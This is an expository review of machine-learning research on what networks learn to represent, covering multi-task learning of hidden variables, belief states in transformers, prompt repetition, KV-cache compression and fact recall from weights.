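Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove that a network that answers enough different questions well must hold an estimate of the hidden variables behind them. Their task starts with a hidden point x* with D coordinates, each between −0.5 and 0.5. At every time step, the network receives a new noisy measurement of the point, scrambled by a fixed random network so that the coordinates aren't directly visible. It must then answer N yes/no questions at once. Question i is whether cᵢ·x* is greater than bᵢ, that is, on which side of a straight boundary the point lies.

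The theorem covers any network that gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question. If there is noise, N is at least D, and the vectors cᵢ span all D directions, then the network's state must contain μ, the best estimate of the point from the measurements so far. When the noise is Gaussian, μ is the average of the unscrambled measurements.

To see why, take each cᵢ to have length 1 and let σ be the size of the noise. After t measurements, the correct probability is

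P(yes) = Φ( √t · (cᵢ·μ − bᵢ) / σ ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ always increases, so the probability reveals how far μ is from the boundary. Distances from D boundaries in independent directions fix μ completely. Because the network computes its answers from its state alone, the state must hold at least as much information as the answers do.

In two dimensions, take the boundaries (1, 0) and (0, 1) with both offsets at zero. With σ = 0.2 and four measurements, σ/√t is 0.1. If the network answers 84% and 31%, μ lies 0.1 to the right of the first boundary and 0.05 below the second, so μ is (0.1, −0.05). If the boundaries are instead (1, 0) and (2, 0), there are still D questions, but both are only about whether the first coordinate is positive. The answers don't constrain the second coordinate, so a network could ignore it and still answer perfectly.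 Changing the offsets wouldn't help, since both questions would still depend only on the first coordinate.

Noise matters because it makes the correct answers graded. Without it, a perfect network answers "yes" and "no" with certainty for both (0.1, −0.05) and (0.4, −0.3), so its answers reveal only the quadrant. With noise, the network has to be less confident near a boundary, so its confidence reveals how far away the boundary is. The lottery tickets in the theorems about agents served the same purpose by making an agent's choices depend on exact probabilities.

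The theorem also covers how easily the estimate can be read. Models ordinarily produce yes/no outputs by passing a score through an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ, so the scores are roughly proportional to the distances. A linear probe can therefore recover μ from the scores.

Vafidis and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a fixed-size state forward. With D = 2, they trained linear probes on points from three quadrants and tested them on the fourth. The median fit (r²) was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the probes had seen all four. They also trained small transformers with the GPT-2 design, which did very well with only two tasks. When they raised D, both kinds of network did badly with fewer than D tasks. Transformers were almost perfect with D or more, while recurrent networks improved more gradually when D was high.

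A recurrent network trained without noise didn't form the two-dimensional map of positions that the other networks formed. Extra noise during training made the probes generalise better, even though it lowered accuracy on the training tasks to just over 90%. Training on three tasks with more noise could improve the probes' generalisation as much as training on 12 tasks with less.

Real networks are not optimal, but if their errors on different tasks are independent and average to zero, the error in the recovered estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The requirement also covers only μ, so the network needn't remember the order of the measurements, just as the order of the coin tosses didn't matter.

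### How many tasks, and what kind

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found a similar threshold without a stream of noisy evidence. They hid five variables in a tangled input of about 200 dimensions and trained ordinary layered networks to classify the inputs using random yes/no boundaries. With one task, activity in the last layer before the output collapsed almost to a line. With one or two tasks, the networks appeared to discard most of what the tasks didn't need.

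As Johnston and Fusi added tasks, probes trained on half of the possible inputs began to work on the other half. Probes for new yes/no questions passed 90% accuracy with eight tasks, and probes for the variables' exact values passed an r² of 0.8 with nine. They explain this by the number of dimensions the answers occupy. P task boundaries in a space of D variables produce answers that vary in roughly min(P, D) independent ways, and training strengthens a part of the representation with that many dimensions. Once P exceeds D, further tasks mostly reuse the same directions.

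Their networks kept information that the tasks didn't require. The boundaries in the basic experiment run through the centre of the space, so doubling all five variables never changes an answer. The probes could still read the variables' magnitudes. So although the guarantee given by Vafidis and colleagues requires noise, networks can preserve this kind of information without it.

The kind of task made a large difference. In another experiment, Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to "yes" or "no". Networks trained only on these grid tasks didn't develop a readable map of the five variables, even with 15 tasks. They must still have kept some information about the variables. Splitting each variable in two gives 32 cells, and 15 random assignments will almost always give any two cells different sets of answers, so an accurate network has to encode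 which cell an input is in. It could encode this in a form that a linear probe can't carry over from one part of the space to another. When Johnston and Fusi combined 15 straight-boundary tasks with 45 grid tasks, the networks still developed a readable map.

*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (Lei, Ito and Bashivan, 2024) reports the same contrast in a working memory task with pictures of objects. Recurrent networks saw a series of pictures and had to judge whether the current one matched the picture one, two or three steps earlier in location, category or exact identity. The input came from a frozen image network, and probes could read all three features from that input with at least 99.5% accuracy. Networks trained on only one feature generally preserved the other two poorly. In networks trained on all three, probes read the features that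 the current task didn't need with more than 85% accuracy.

The networks received a code for the current task with every picture, so they could have discarded the features that task didn't need, but training on several features made them keep the whole object. In the two designs that use gates to control what enters memory, a probe trained during one task often failed during another because the network stored the same feature differently. In the third and simplest design, probes trained during one task also worked during others.

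The amount of data for each task also matters. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, calculated which representation would best help a simple linear learner with new yes/no tasks. On average, hidden variables that vary little have little effect on the answers. When examples are scarce, the best representation gives these variables very little of its total variation, because the learner has too little data to determine whether they matter. When examples are plentiful, it gives them a larger share. This result describes the ideal representation, and even when examples are scarce the variables are still faintly present in it, so a sensitive enough probe could read them.

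Two networks trained on the same tasks can also differ because they use different activation functions. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer. They found that tanh networks tended to mirror the structure of the answers, while ReLU networks retained more of the raw input.

Training on more tasks doesn't automatically sort the information into separate variables either. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2023), Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues show that linear heads can perform exactly as well with any reversible linear mixture of the true factors as with the factors themselves. They prove that training will separate the factors if each task depends on only a few of them, the selection varies enough between tasks, and training forces every head to use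 as few features as possible. Someone with labelled examples can still train a linear probe to recover a factor from a mixture, but the individual numbers in the representation are harder to interpret for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### Millions of questions in one task

What counts as one task is partly a matter of naming, since a single task can include many different questions. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 cities. The models saw only code numbers for the cities and the right answers, not the coordinates. One task was to give the distance between two cities, which gives about 12.9 million different questions. Probes could read the coordinates from most models trained on a single task, as expected when each city appears in thousands of questions.

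Training on more tasks made the models' representations more alike. Park compared them with CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry. For models with no tasks in common, the score rose when each learned two tasks instead of one, and levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers tested. No model could learn to decide whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but models could learn it alongside any other task.

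The model didn't always add new cities to its shared map. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After training on questions about angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on questions about distance, it could use them only for distance. When Park trained on several tasks at once, some of them kept the new cities from joining the map. A model can therefore have a broad, well-organised store of facts and still learn a new fact in a form it can use for only one kind of question.

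### Predicting the next word

Next-word prediction, the main training task of language models, contains far more kinds of question than Park's geometry. The model may have to predict a quantity in a recipe, a legal move in a chess record, or the result of a calculation in a page of solved exercises. It is usually scored by the negative log of the probability it gave the actual next token, the same measure that defines usable information. On average this score is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly right, so training rewards graded answers, as noise does in the yes/no tasks.

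*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies the idea of a sufficient representation to next-token prediction, where a summary of a text needs to keep only the distinctions that change the probabilities of the next token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that this is a weaker requirement than keeping every distinction that changes the probabilities of the rest of the text.

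Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why a model trained only to predict the next token may still need to keep information about more than that token. One of their examples is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, in that order. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next. Each new digit updates the reader's belief state, which is the posterior over these three possibilities. The table compares two beginnings.

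| Digits so far | What the reader can infer | Chance that the next digit is 0 | If it is 0, the digit after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random digit comes next | 50% | Certainly 0 |
| 10 | The last digit was either the random one or the fixed 0 | 50% | Certainly 1 |

Both beginnings give the same prediction for the next digit, so a summary sufficient for that prediction could merge them. One digit later, the merged summary would be wrong in half the cases. Training scores predictions at every position, so it rewards keeping the beginnings separate, but only through later predictions.

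For a recurrent network, whose state is its only record of earlier tokens, this is a theorem. To predict every token as well as possible, the network must distinguish any two texts that differ in the probability of some continuation. A transformer can use its entries for earlier tokens to recompute the belief state, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position.

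They tested this on a source that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ. An ideal reader of this source passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. They trained a transformer on the source's output and fitted a linear map from the states of all layers together to the belief states. Distances between belief states in the transformer closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

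No single layer held the whole belief state, and the last layer represented it poorly. This makes sense because the last layer only has to support the next prediction, so it can lose distinctions that matter later without making that prediction worse. Training also produced a linear representation, which makes the belief state easier to read than the task requires. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the same task perfectly without one.

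The sources in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the model's residual stream, so a model would have to compress it and lose some information. A sequel, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the correlations between processes are lost first. The experiment combined five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking all their joint possibilities takes 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes ten. When the processes were independent, separate tracking lost nothing, and the trained transformer used about ten dimensions. When they were not quite independent, the transformer still began by tracking them separately, and added dimensions only later in training,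 in response to the remaining error. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports similarly separate representations for processes that influence each other.

Belief states also appear in full-sized models that nobody trained on such sources. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, most of which they designed themselves. The models learned to predict each source from the sequence alone. Linear probes recovered the belief state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. In two of the four families of sources, the probes recovered more than the next-letter probabilities could explain. When the researchers replaced the belief state inside a model with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match.

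These scores overstate how well the models track the source, because probes also did surprisingly well when the models read simplified sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. The researchers also chose sources that the models could predict well, and they leave open whether the information beyond the next letter affects any later prediction.

### What prediction leaves unrewarded

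Some questions have answers that never change the probability of any later token. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, and a planet's mass is almost such an answer there. The path of a planet around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, though the force on it is proportional to that mass. The model predicted orbits very accurately. When the researchers then trained it on a small set of examples to report forces, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data. It may have failed partly because orbits alone don't fully determine the forces.

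They found a subtler gap in Othello, a board game in which different positions can allow the same next moves. They gave each position a random label, retrained a model on a few examples, and checked which other positions received the same label. The model tended to generalise by legal next moves rather than by the board position. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that seven language models trained to predict moves all learned the layout of the board.

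The two findings are compatible. A model has to track the board to predict moves later in the game, so it should represent the board somewhere. But if the last layer keeps mostly what is needed to predict the next move, as it did with the random bits, a model retrained on a few examples will pick up the legal moves from that layer first.

Other distinctions do affect the text but may come up too rarely to be worth the space, like the rare question about the eight-fact record. If a detail matters once in a million tokens and knowing it would reduce the loss by two bits each time, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.000002 bits per token.

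Training also rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. When most writers repeat the same mistake, the best prediction is that mistake, and the model is rewarded for knowing the correct answer only when predicting texts that depend on it. Training rewards a model even less for being able to answer questions about its own workings. For example, documents written before a model existed don't depend on whether it used a patient's postcode to predict a diagnosis, so predicting them never rewarded the model for keeping a record of whether it did.

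## Reading a text before or after the question is known

Training on a wide range of questions prepares a model for many of them, but each text it is later given usually comes with only a few. If the model reads the question first, it can discard everything irrelevant as it reads the text. Otherwise, it must either keep enough to answer any question that might follow, like the machine with the eight-fact record, or keep the text in a form that it can work on later.

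### Two kinds of context memory

When the question arrives, a recurrent model has only its fixed-size state to work from, so it can't recover a detail that an earlier update overwrote.

After reading a text, a transformer still has an entry for every token, made up of two lists of numbers per layer, a key and a value. To process a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and takes an average of the values, weighted towards the closest matches. A question can therefore trigger new computation over the whole text. If someone asks whether two clauses of a contract contradict each other, the model can look up both clauses and compare them, even if it didn't do so while reading. The model may therefore be able to detect the contradiction once the question arrives, even if a probe found no sign of it in the entries beforehand.

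This store, known as the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model's weights. For Qwen2.5-14B, the entries for 120,000 tokens take about 33 gigabytes, while the weights take 28 gigabytes (Kim, Kim and colleagues, *KVzip*, 2025). Some recent models compromise by using full attention in only some layers. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 as hybrids of this kind.

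### Why the order of reading matters

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) uses set disjointness, a standard problem in the theory of communication, to explain the effect of reading order. A machine reads a set A, then a set B, and must decide whether they share an element.

Suppose A contains 1,000 of the numbers from 1 to 2,048, and B contains five. If A comes first, the machine needs a different state for every possible A. Any two candidates for A differ in at least one number, and B might consist of that number and four others that neither candidate contains. The right answer would then differ between the two, so they can't share a state. Telling all the candidates apart takes about 2,040 bits. If B comes first, the machine can store it in about 48 bits and check the numbers in A against it as they arrive.

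A document followed by a question resembles the harder order for set disjointness, because the document contains many facts the question might be about, while the question is short. Arora and colleagues prove that set disjointness is essentially equivalent to a general form of recall, in which a model reads a list of paired items and must then give the partner of any item it receives.

Reading everything twice can remove the dependence on order, because the machine can store the smaller set during the first pass and compare the larger one with it during the second. Arora and colleagues prove that, when the input is repeated, one recurrent design can solve the problem with memory proportional to the size of the smaller set, whichever set comes first. But for a family of models built from convolutions, the memory requirement still grows with the larger set.

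They also trained small recurrent models to name the one element that two sets shared. Each set had between 1 and 1,024 elements, and the researchers varied the size of the models' memory. The models did better when the smaller set came first, and the difference tended to be larger when memory was small. Versions that could use the whole input at once depended less on the order than versions that read strictly from left to right, and they did better when the larger set came first.

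### Repeating the prompt

Arora and colleagues gave 16 recurrent language models a document and a question twice before asking for an answer. By the second reading, a model has already processed the question, so what it stores from the document can depend on the question. They report an average gain of 11.0 ± 1.3 points across six sets of questions that require finding information in a text.

Two of the 16 models in the results are transformers, which gained 8.6 and 10.0 points. The other 14 are recurrent and gained about 11.3 points. The table compares three designs, each with 1.3 billion weights and trained on the same data. Mamba and Based are recurrent, and Based has the larger state.

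| Design | Training tokens | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 billion | 42.5 | 51.1 | 8.6 |
| Based | 10 billion | 31.8 | 44.2 | 12.4 |
| Mamba | 10 billion | 25.1 | 38.2 | 13.1 |
| Transformer | 50 billion | 47.8 | 57.8 | 10.0 |
| Based | 50 billion | 40.3 | 51.8 | 11.5 |
| Mamba | 50 billion | 34.7 | 46.5 | 11.8 |

A transformer has entries for every token after a single reading, so a shortage of memory can't explain its gain from a second. Most of the recurrent models' gain may therefore have a cause other than memory. Memory still seems to matter, because the recurrent models gained somewhat more than the transformer and remained well behind it. With 50 billion training tokens, Mamba trailed the transformer by 13.1 points after one reading and by 11.3 after two.

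A likely cause of the shared gain is that these models process text from left to right. A transformer computes the entries for a document's first sentence without using the rest of the document or the question that follows. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, so the model can use the question when it computes the second copy's entries.

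*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives the same explanation for results with Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt improved performance in 47 of 70 tests and reduced it in none. Repetition made little difference when they reasoned first. Models trained to reason often learn to restate parts of the request, so they may already get some of the benefit.

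*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt performance on three question-answering datasets. This fits the left-to-right explanation, because a second copy of the question after the text would leave the text's entries unchanged. However, the two studies used different models and tests.

### Preparing for later tokens

A model can also work something out in advance, before anything calls for it. Training can reward this, because the error on a later token affects how the model adjusts its computation at earlier positions. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the error at position j, the total gradient is

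Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms in which j is greater than i reward the model for computing something at one position that it will need at a later one. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. They distinguish two reasons why an early state might help with later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that is useless for the current token because it will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the current token also happens to help with later ones. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching but still allows breadcrumbs.

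The first task rewards preparation. The model reads a stream of random numbers, and at most positions the correct output is the current number. With probability p, it is instead the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can easily compute one sine at each position and add them up later, but it has difficulty computing ten at once.

When p is 1%, each sine has less than a 10% chance of ever being needed. A two-layer transformer with ordinary training computed the sines anyway, and probes could read each one at its own position after the first layer. The network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. A rarely needed result can therefore be worth computing in advance if storing it takes little of the available space. This network could store 128 numbers at each position.

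Ordinary text gave much weaker evidence of preparation. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens. Some had myopic training, which gives a model no incentive to prepare for later tokens. The average error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that couldn't use earlier tokens. The myopic model thus got about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model got from context. The difference between the two kinds of training grew with model size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

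*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) looked for pre-caching in Gemma 2. The researchers trained linear predictors to use a single internal state to guess tokens up to five places further ahead. These predictors relied less on the features that pre-caching produced than on features useful for the immediate next token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. But a linear predictor could miss an intermediate result that the model uses only later, combined with other information.

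How much a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that when models generated strings from an artificial grammar, their early computation mainly held information about the next few tokens. When the models had to find a path through a network, their early computation held information about steps much further ahead.

### Preparing for a user's question

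Developers can also prompt an otherwise idle model to prepare for questions about a text. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into a background text and a question. The model first saw only the background, drew inferences that might be useful, and rewrote the text to include them. It later received the question with the rewritten text in place of the original.

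With this preparation, models needed only about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy on both school-level word problems and harder competition problems, though OpenAI's o1 gained little on the competition problems. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems. But when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had plenty of time to work on a word problem after seeing the question, preparation made the results slightly worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that notes unrelated to the question may have been distracting.

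Preparation takes fewer tokens per question when several questions share a text. Lin and colleagues assumed that one token generated while the user waits is equivalent to ten generated beforehand. Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. Under this weighting, a single question takes the equivalent of 22,000 tokens with preparation and 10,000 without, so preparing is wasteful. With ten questions, preparation reduces the weighted total per question from 10,000 to 4,000, a factor of 2.5. In their experiments with ten questions per text, preparation also reduced this total by a factor of up to 2.5.

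One experiment tested whether preparation works best for expected questions. It sorted word problems into five groups by how predictable their questions were, measured by the log-probability that another language model, Llama2-70B, assigned to each question given the background. The advantage of preparing was larger for the more predictable groups. The more predictable questions were also much simpler, so the comparison doesn't fully separate predictability from difficulty.

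### Keeping only what the current question needs

An application that calls a model many times often has to shorten the text it carries from one call to the next. It usually knows the current question and can keep the passages needed to answer it, but later questions will depend on the same shortened text. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well the shortened text serves those later questions.

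Their main test used 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with several questions about each paragraph. They treated the first question as known and the others as hidden until they had shortened the paragraph. A language model, gpt-6-luna, judged whether each sentence was necessary for the known question, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring sentences. The same model then answered all the questions from those sentences. For comparison, they also shortened paragraphs by deleting sentences at random.

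One paragraph is about the poet Pushkin. The known question was whether he was a published and recognised author, so the selection kept two sentences about his early success. A hidden question was what happened to him in 1820. The selection had deleted the sentence with the answer, which was that the government transferred him from the capital.

Keeping 25% of the tokens, selected for the known question, raised accuracy on that question by an average of 11.4 points over random deletion. On hidden questions the difference was −0.4 points (95% interval −1.5 to 0.6), so there was no detectable gain. Two established methods that also select text for the known question, LongLLMLingua and MMR, showed the same pattern.

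The average combines two opposite effects. For almost every question, annotators had marked the sentences that contain the evidence. Hidden questions that shared an evidence sentence with the known question gained 4.3 points, because the text kept for the known question also contained evidence for them. Those with separate evidence lost 2.9 points, because the selection kept 18% of their evidence, compared with 25% for random deletion.

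To test whether the missing evidence caused the errors, Yao and colleagues took hidden questions that the model had answered correctly from the full text but incorrectly from the shortened one. When they restored all the deleted evidence, 86% of these answers became correct again, compared with 21% when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

Even when asked to choose sentences containing facts that a reader was likely to ask about, gpt-6-luna again had accuracy on hidden questions close to that of random deletion. LLMLingua-2 instead deletes individual words, scoring each one without seeing any question, and it beat random sentence deletion on hidden questions by 12.5 points. The table shows results for hidden questions with annotated evidence when each method kept 25% of the tokens.

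| What remains | Correct answers | Content words of the evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Sentences for the known question | 67.9% | 24.3% |
| Random words | 70.8% | 25.2% |
| Words chosen by LLMLingua-2 | 80.8% | 48.0% |
| Half sentences for the known question, half LLMLingua-2 words | 76.6% | 37.3% |

LLMLingua-2 tends to drop words such as "the" and "of" first, which leaves more room for names, dates and other content words. In an exploratory analysis, Yao and colleagues compared methods that kept the same share of content words, and LLMLingua-2's advantage over random sentences shrank from 12.5 to 7.3 points. Much of the gain therefore comes from fitting more content into the same space, which doesn't require guessing the question.

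The ranking reverses in other settings. In Evidence Inference, a collection of claims about clinical trials, selecting sentences for the known claim beat LLMLingua-2 by 12.2 points on later claims when both methods aimed to keep about 25% of the text. This comparison slightly favours sentence selection, which kept 28.9% of the tokens, while LLMLingua-2 kept 25.8%. When both methods kept about half the text, their results did not detectably differ. Even later claims with separate evidence did 9.8 points better than under random deletion, because the selection kept 46% of their evidence, although Yao and colleagues had predicted no gain for these claims.

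Sentence-style selection also did best on τ-bench, which contains records of AI agents handling customer requests. Later steps in these records require exact identifiers, such as order numbers. Selecting whole turns and tool outputs for the current step beat random deletion by 22.3 points on later steps. LLMLingua-2 beat random deletion by 4.0 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Selection kept the needed identifier for 66% of later questions, compared with 52% for LLMLingua-2 and 42% for random deletion.

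Results on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against a text, are harder to interpret. Sentence selection raised accuracy on later claims by 17.2 points. But a model can label a claim correctly even when the shortened text no longer supports it, perhaps by using facts it learned in training. When Yao and colleagues scored the answers against the evidence that remained, the gain disappeared. LLMLingua-2's gain of 21.0 points has a similar weakness. The model still labelled 56% of true claims as supported after LLMLingua-2 had removed at least four-fifths of the content words in their evidence, compared with 27% when random sentence deletion had removed as much. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the context memory contains the fact.

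### Compressing a transformer's memory

SnapKV, a widely used method for reducing the number of entries in a transformer's KV cache, keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last 64 tokens of the prompt. If the question comes at the end of the prompt, those tokens include it.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, measured how much access to the question helps SnapKV and five other methods. They compared each method with the best of three trivial rules, usually the one that keeps the start of the text and the most recent part. On a scale from 0 to 1, SnapKV scored 0.132 above the best trivial rule when the question was available and 0.066 below it when it wasn't. KeyDiff, which keeps tokens with unusual keys and doesn't use the question, scored 0.183 above the best trivial rule when the question was available and 0.171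 above it when it wasn't.

These figures come from RULER, a benchmark that hides facts in long, often repetitive filler, where an unusual fact is easy to spot. On natural text, KeyDiff's advantage was smaller, and other methods matched or beat it.

Kim and colleagues designed KVzip to preserve the whole text for any question. It has the model repeat the text and keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention during the repetition. These entries also tend to matter for summarising the text, reasoning about it and answering questions about it. KVzip reduced the cache to between a third and a quarter of its size with negligible loss. Methods that choose entries for a particular question did worse on later questions, even when they kept 90% of the cache.

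This approach fails when the cache must be much smaller. In *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, Shi (2026) used RULER to test caches that kept 5% of their entries. In each case, the model processed some extra text after the document, and the method kept the entries that received the most attention. The table shows how the choice of extra text affected the score.

| Extra text | Score |
|---|---|
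| The whole document again | 37.8 |
| The whole document again, with an improved attention measure | 58.9 |
| The question | 47.0 |
| The question and its correct answer | 93.5 |
| No compression | 94.7 |

The model attends to the relevant entries mainly while it produces the answer, so knowing the question is not enough here. Shi concludes from the score of 93.5 that a 5% cache is large enough. That is true for one question at a time, but the method chose new entries for each question, so the result doesn't show that a single 5% cache could answer all of them.

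Another of Shi's experiments shows how much a compressed cache can depend on the questions it was built for. The model listed the specific facts in each document, and the method kept the cache entries the model attended to while processing this list. The model scored between 94.7 and 96.5 on tasks where the list included 96–97% of the hidden facts, but only 0.0 and 6.5 on two tasks where the list included 14–15% of them.

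Shi's own method, Attic-KV, has the model write questions about the document and answer them by quoting it. The method adds some distinctive passages and keeps the cache entries that all this material attends to. With 3% of the cache, Qwen3-8B scored 73.4, compared with 31.5 when it reread the whole document and 96.5 without compression. Attic-KV still failed on the two tasks that the fact list had missed.

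Two related methods also improve on rereading everything. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) has the model reread only the tokens that a quick first pass marks as informative. With 2% of the cache, it beat the next-best method on a version of RULER by more than 40 points. *RestoreKV* (Baek, Shin and Kong, 2026) supplements the original entries that remain after deletion with new ones. Before the deletion, a few special tokens attend to the full cache and produce new entries that summarize the information about to be lost. The method scored 86.4 on RULER with a cache one-sixteenth of the original size.

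### Training a memory for one text

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, go further and train all the entries. They freeze the language model and adjust a small set of keys and values, called a cartridge, until the model behaves as if it had the whole text in its context. Researchers can train cartridges for the same text on different questions and compare the results, which gives unusually direct evidence about the effect of expected questions.

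The first cartridge was trained only to predict the text itself, word by word. It memorised the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but the model did poorly on other kinds of request, such as questions that required reasoning about the text. The cartridge held the information, since the model could reproduce the text, but in a form that the model couldn't use for other purposes.

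They then had the model hold conversations with itself about parts of the text, and trained the cartridge to reproduce the answers the model gave when it could see those parts. These cartridges matched the full cache on long-document tests while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Preparing one took about half an hour on eight high-end processors, so the method makes sense only for texts that people will ask about many times.

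A wider range of practice questions usually helped. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared starting the conversations with a single general instruction and with five kinds of instruction, such as requests to summarise the text or to put its information to practical use. With five kinds, the score rose from 24.1 to 32.0 on a test of translation from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, and from 43.6 to 48.4 on questions about medical records. Scores on questions about scientific papers did not rise significantly, perhaps because those questions required less reasoning.

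*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) describes a faster alternative that calculates a small set of entries to reproduce the attention results of the full cache. This method was more accurate than cartridges when the memory was 50 times smaller than the original, but less accurate on some tests when the memory was 100 times smaller.

### Specialising a memory and keeping the original

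A compressor that is given the question may not use it. In *Beyond Compressing Everything*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined SeleCom, an earlier system that reads the question along with the document and writes a short memory. SeleCom produced very similar memories for different questions about the same document. Its training rewarded correct final answers, so it didn't directly encourage the memories to differ.

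Zhang and colleagues added that pressure by training their own compressor, CoMem, on several questions about each document and penalising it when the memories were too similar. With memories 32 times shorter than the documents, CoMem reached 62% accuracy on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different passages, compared with 34% for SeleCom. CoMem differs from SeleCom in other ways too, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

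A system can also keep the full store and choose which parts to use at each step. *PREM* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the stored entries into chunks of 100 tokens. The model uses the detailed entries for the ten most relevant chunks and an average for each of the others. When it needs different evidence, it produces a special token that triggers a new selection from the original entries, so a poor choice at one step doesn't prevent it from using the right passage later. With texts of 32,000 tokens, this method beat the strongest competing one by up to 10 points on exact answers.

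Keeping the original helps only if the system finds the right part of it. In the τ-bench test, Yao and colleagues also tried a system that worked from a shortened record and could fetch the deleted parts. It answered 69.1% of the later questions correctly, compared with 88.8% when the model had the full record, and it used slightly more tokens.

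## Facts stored in the weights: whether training questions decide what can be recalled

When a model has no text to consult, it has to answer from its weights. Next-word prediction stores facts there, but it trains the model on a particular kind of question about each one. If an article about the film *Oppenheimer* mentions halfway through that it was edited by Jennifer Lame, training rewards the model for predicting her name from all the preceding text. It doesn't reward the model for answering "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?" or "Which film did Jennifer Lame edit?"

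### One hundred thousand invented people

The idea that a model can memorise a fact perfectly and still be unable to answer a plain question about it comes largely from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus the city where the employer has its headquarters. Each person's six-sentence biography listed these details in a fixed order and gave the person's name only in the first sentence.

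They trained a small transformer from scratch on all the biographies. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of these held-out people but not on any questions about them.

By the end of the first stage, the model predicted the first token of each detail in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After the second, it could answer nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning set. It got 9.7% of questions about the held-out people right, and more than half of that score came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. A model more than five times larger, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

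Changing the training data made a large difference:

| Training | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography each, then questions | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded biographies, then questions | 41% |
| One biography in five different sentence orders, then questions | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording and order, then questions | 96.6% |
| One biography each, with questions mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

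The 96.6% is the more interesting of the two high scores because the model saw no questions while it was storing the facts. But reordering the sentences changes the information the model has when it predicts each fact. When the sentence about the employer comes first, the model must predict the employer from the name alone, which is nearly the same task as answering a question about it.

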